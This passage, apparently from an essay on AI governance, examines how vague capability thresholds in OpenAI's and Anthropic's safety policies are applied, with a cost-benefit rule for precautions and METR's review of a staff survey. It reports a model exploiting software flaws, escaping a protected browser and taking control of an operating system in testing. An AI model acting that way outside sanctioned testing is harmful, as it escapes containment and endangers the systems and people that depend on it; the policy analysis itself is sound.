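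By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

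The company had applied the lower level, "High", on weaker evidence several times before:

| Model | Field | What OpenAI claimed | Level it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence of reaching High | High |
| gpt-5-thinking | Biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence of reaching High | High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Cybersecurity | "Very capable", but does not reach High | Below High |
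| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | No definitive evidence, but cannot rule High out | High |
| Astra, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | Cannot rule Critical out | Not yet Critical, but stricter controls |
| Astra, September 2026 | Cybersecurity | Meets Critical | Critical |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* gives the threshold for High in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that he couldn't say for sure that the model would do this, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* gives the same kind of reason for OpenAI's first High classification in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied the label and the safeguards together for these earlier models, but for Astra it tightened security in August and did not apply the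 label until September.

All these decisions reverse the burden of proof. Usually, a company adds safeguards once somebody shows that a model has reached the level, but here it adds them unless somebody shows that the model hasn't. Suppose a rule applied to any AGI in the series of 1,001 systems, where the borderline cases begin at 700 tasks and the clear cases at 950. The rule would apply from 950 tasks under the usual burden and from 700 under the reversed one. Either way, nobody would have to decide which borderline systems count as AGI.

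The lower limit is also blurred, however. OpenAI was confident that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High but not that GPT-5.3-Codex did, and there must be possible models between the two for which it would be unsure even whether it could rule High out. Reversing the burden of proof moves the difficult decision to a lower level of capability, where a mistake is less dangerous.

"Cannot rule out" can also express doubt about what a model can do or about what the threshold means. In August OpenAI didn't yet know everything Astra could do, and three weeks of testing helped with that, but testing can't show how many systems count as "many". The expert work OpenAI described in September covered only two systems, a browser and an operating system, though both are important targets. Its plain-language summary of the threshold also changed "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each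 step", which seems to allow a little more help. I suspect Astra would count as Critical on most reasonable readings, but OpenAI was still interpreting its own vague wording.

People can easily mistake a precaution for a finding. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Altman called it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Fortune (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI believed the model was good enough to enable real harm, although the same article quoted the company's admission that it had no definitive evidence. Similarly, if a company announced safeguards because it couldn't rule out that a model was an AGI, some news outlets could report that AGI had arrived.

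In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision on ChatGPT agent as a model for other developers. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* objected that OpenAI's standard for High security was itself so vague that outsiders couldn't check whether the company had met it. The standard matters as much as the threshold, because an early trigger achieves little if the company can satisfy the resulting duty with almost any measure.

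Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, admitted when it rewrote its safety policy that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models came out before such studies could finish. Anthropic took the precautions anyway. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but uncertainty about whether a model has crossed one is a weak argument to put to a competitor.

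### How likely does the danger have to be?

Nobody can rule out every danger, so a company that took every precaution it couldn't prove unnecessary would never release anything. Companies therefore need some idea of how likely a danger must be to justify a precaution.

A council faces the same problem when deciding whether to salt the roads. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would prevent and p the probability that it is needed. Salting every night costs C each time, while never salting costs pL on average, so the council should salt when:

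- p > C/L

If salting costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20 on an icy night, the council should salt whenever the chance of ice is above 5%. It doesn't need to believe ice is likely, and it would be right to salt on many nights when no ice forms.

The rule also shows why one level needn't trigger every precaution at once. With the same loss of 20, and taking each precaution separately:

| Precaution | Cost | Take it when p is above |
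|---|---|---|
| Monitor what the model does | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Restrict who can use it | 1 | 5% |
| Stop training for several months | 8 | 40% |

The costs are invented, and the threshold in each row applies only if the precaution would prevent the whole loss. If restricting access prevented only half the loss, its threshold would be 10%.

To use this rule, the company has to estimate the chance of an event, such as somebody using the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a clairvoyant could say whether that would happen. The company doesn't have to decide whether its model "is Critical". A vague word can still usefully label a group of models that deserve attention, but the decision no longer depends on exactly where the word stops applying.

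The estimates can be much less exact than the formula. If experts put the chance between 2% and 10%, the 5% rule doesn't settle what to do, though it would if they all said 20%. Very large losses also make the formula hard to use. If L is the death of everyone, even a minute probability can justify an enormous burden, and people then have to ask whether the precaution has disastrous risks of its own, such as leaving AI development to a more careless developer.

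The threshold for acting also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a company would pay the full cost of restricting access but suffer only a tenth of the harm from an attack. Its own loss would be 2 instead of 20, so the precaution would be worthwhile for the company only above a probability of 50%, while everyone else would want it to act at 5%. The company could therefore act far too late even if it were honest about the probability.

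### From junior researchers to doubled progress

Anthropic has also tried to replace a broad idea with a narrower one. It worries about AI that speeds up AI research, since rapid progress could bring other dangers before anyone was ready. Its March 2025 policy set one threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and another for dramatically accelerating the growth in AI's effective computing power.

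To judge whether a model had reached the entry-level threshold, Anthropic increasingly relied on surveying its staff. In the survey for the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, none of seven researchers thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job. One estimated it had raised productivity by about 100%, and five others estimated 15% to 40%.

By February 2026, Anthropic's tests were nearly useless for ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily have ruled this out. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on people's impressions and on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

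METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Five people at first chose something higher than the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly gave the lowest answer. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but noted that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. The form was titled as a survey about a higher safety level, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

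Under the precaution rule, the form's lowest answer seems especially unhelpful, because someone who thought the chance was 40% would tick the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%. If the right time to act is when the chance reaches 5%, even 16 identical answers can't show whether it has. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage. It agreed with Anthropic that a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very unlikely, but based this largely on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

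On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) called the assessments this method requires "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a report on the danger of sabotage for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that one duty no longer depended on whether a model crossed the threshold of being able to replace a junior researcher.

Later that month it replaced the threshold. The version of July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two alternatives. One is that the company's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires that:

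- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities
- this is double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI
- automated research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, so that still faster progress seems likely to follow

A footnote explains what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation as the year before and become three times as efficient with it, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate contains two years' progress, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold. The footnote also warns that doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling the rate of progress, because research also needs computers and time. The person who reported a 100% gain from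 Sonnet 4.5 might therefore have been right even if AI progress hadn't sped up much.

Anthropic has had to clarify this condition twice. The first version referred to compressing two years of progress between 2018 and 2024 into one, which readers could take to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. In April the company said it meant faster progress. In July it addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose capabilities rise by 10 points a year on some index, as they did before, but would have slowed to 5 without help from AI. AI has doubled the rate, but progress is no faster than before, so Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed. In the changelog, the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

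The new condition is narrower, but several of its words are still vague. Suppose that the index rose by 10 points a year until engineers began to use AI for coding, and then by 15 points a year over the next three generations of models. If AI's help in that later period wasn't yet "significant", the fastest unaided rate is 15 points a year, and double that is 30. If the help was significant, the unaided rate is 10 and double is 20. A model that brought progress of 25 points a year would therefore meet the condition only if the earlier help counted as significant. People would also have to agree on the index. Even if they all accepted the rate, they could still disagree about its cause, because "plausibly" and "substantial" are vague too.

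The change still makes disagreements easier to resolve. Two people who disagree about whether a model resembles a junior researcher may be picturing different juniors, but if they disagree about the pace of progress, they can look at the same graph. However, they are now answering a different question. The pace of progress might double because AI runs experiments brilliantly under human direction, as METR suggested, even if no system could do a researcher's whole job. A system that most people would call an AGI might also fail to double the pace if there weren't enough chips.

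### Is it ever better to leave a law vague?

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott has argued that vagueness can be valuable in law, because making a rule precise can also make it arbitrary. Instead of banning child neglect in general terms, for example, Parliament could forbid parents to leave a child under ten alone for more than half an hour. Under that rule, a mother who left her sleeping nine-year-old alone for 35 minutes would be guilty, but a father who left a toddler beside a pond for 20 minutes would not. A court applying a law against "neglect" can consider how dangerous the situation was. Parents can also follow the vague law, since most of them know what neglect looks like.

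Vague words also make a law harder to evade. A developer could avoid the EU's presumption by stopping training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the Commission could still designate the model because of its capabilities or impact. The numerical threshold settles most cases easily, and the Commission can use the vaguer test for unusual ones.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) gives a more political reason for caution about precision. It separates uncertainty about an existing standard, which more data could reduce, from cases in which people have not agreed on a standard. It argues that mathematics alone can't supply the missing standard, so developers should discuss it with the people whom the system will affect and treat dissent as a sign that the specification may need changing. An engineer who picks a number alone may settle a public question without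 anybody noticing. This is a good objection to hidden choices, but people who have argued about a standard in public may still want a number.

When a law's threshold is vague, a small company may be unable to tell whether the law applies to it, and two officials may treat similar models differently. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, partly because such a law lets police and prosecutors choose whom to punish.

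The danger is greater when whoever interprets the rule is also restricted by it. Anthropic decides whether its own models have crossed its research threshold, and crossing it would sometimes require outside review. Its July clarification made the threshold harder to cross. The reason it gave was sensible, since the threshold was meant to catch runaway acceleration, but a company looking for an excuse could have made the same change. Companies don't always choose the interpretation that suits them, though. OpenAI assigned Astra the more burdensome level even though the word "many" gave it room to hesitate.

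Exact wording doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it. A personal commentary on Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some readers, but noted that the company could always revise those commitments. A court's reading of "neglect" is less worrying because the judge has nothing to gain from either answer and a higher court can overrule her.

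Outside reviewers can provide some of that protection for company policies. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR objected that this was inaccurate because one of them had never directly answered, and it expected Anthropic to correct the claim. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had kept the power to veto publication of the review but didn't use it.
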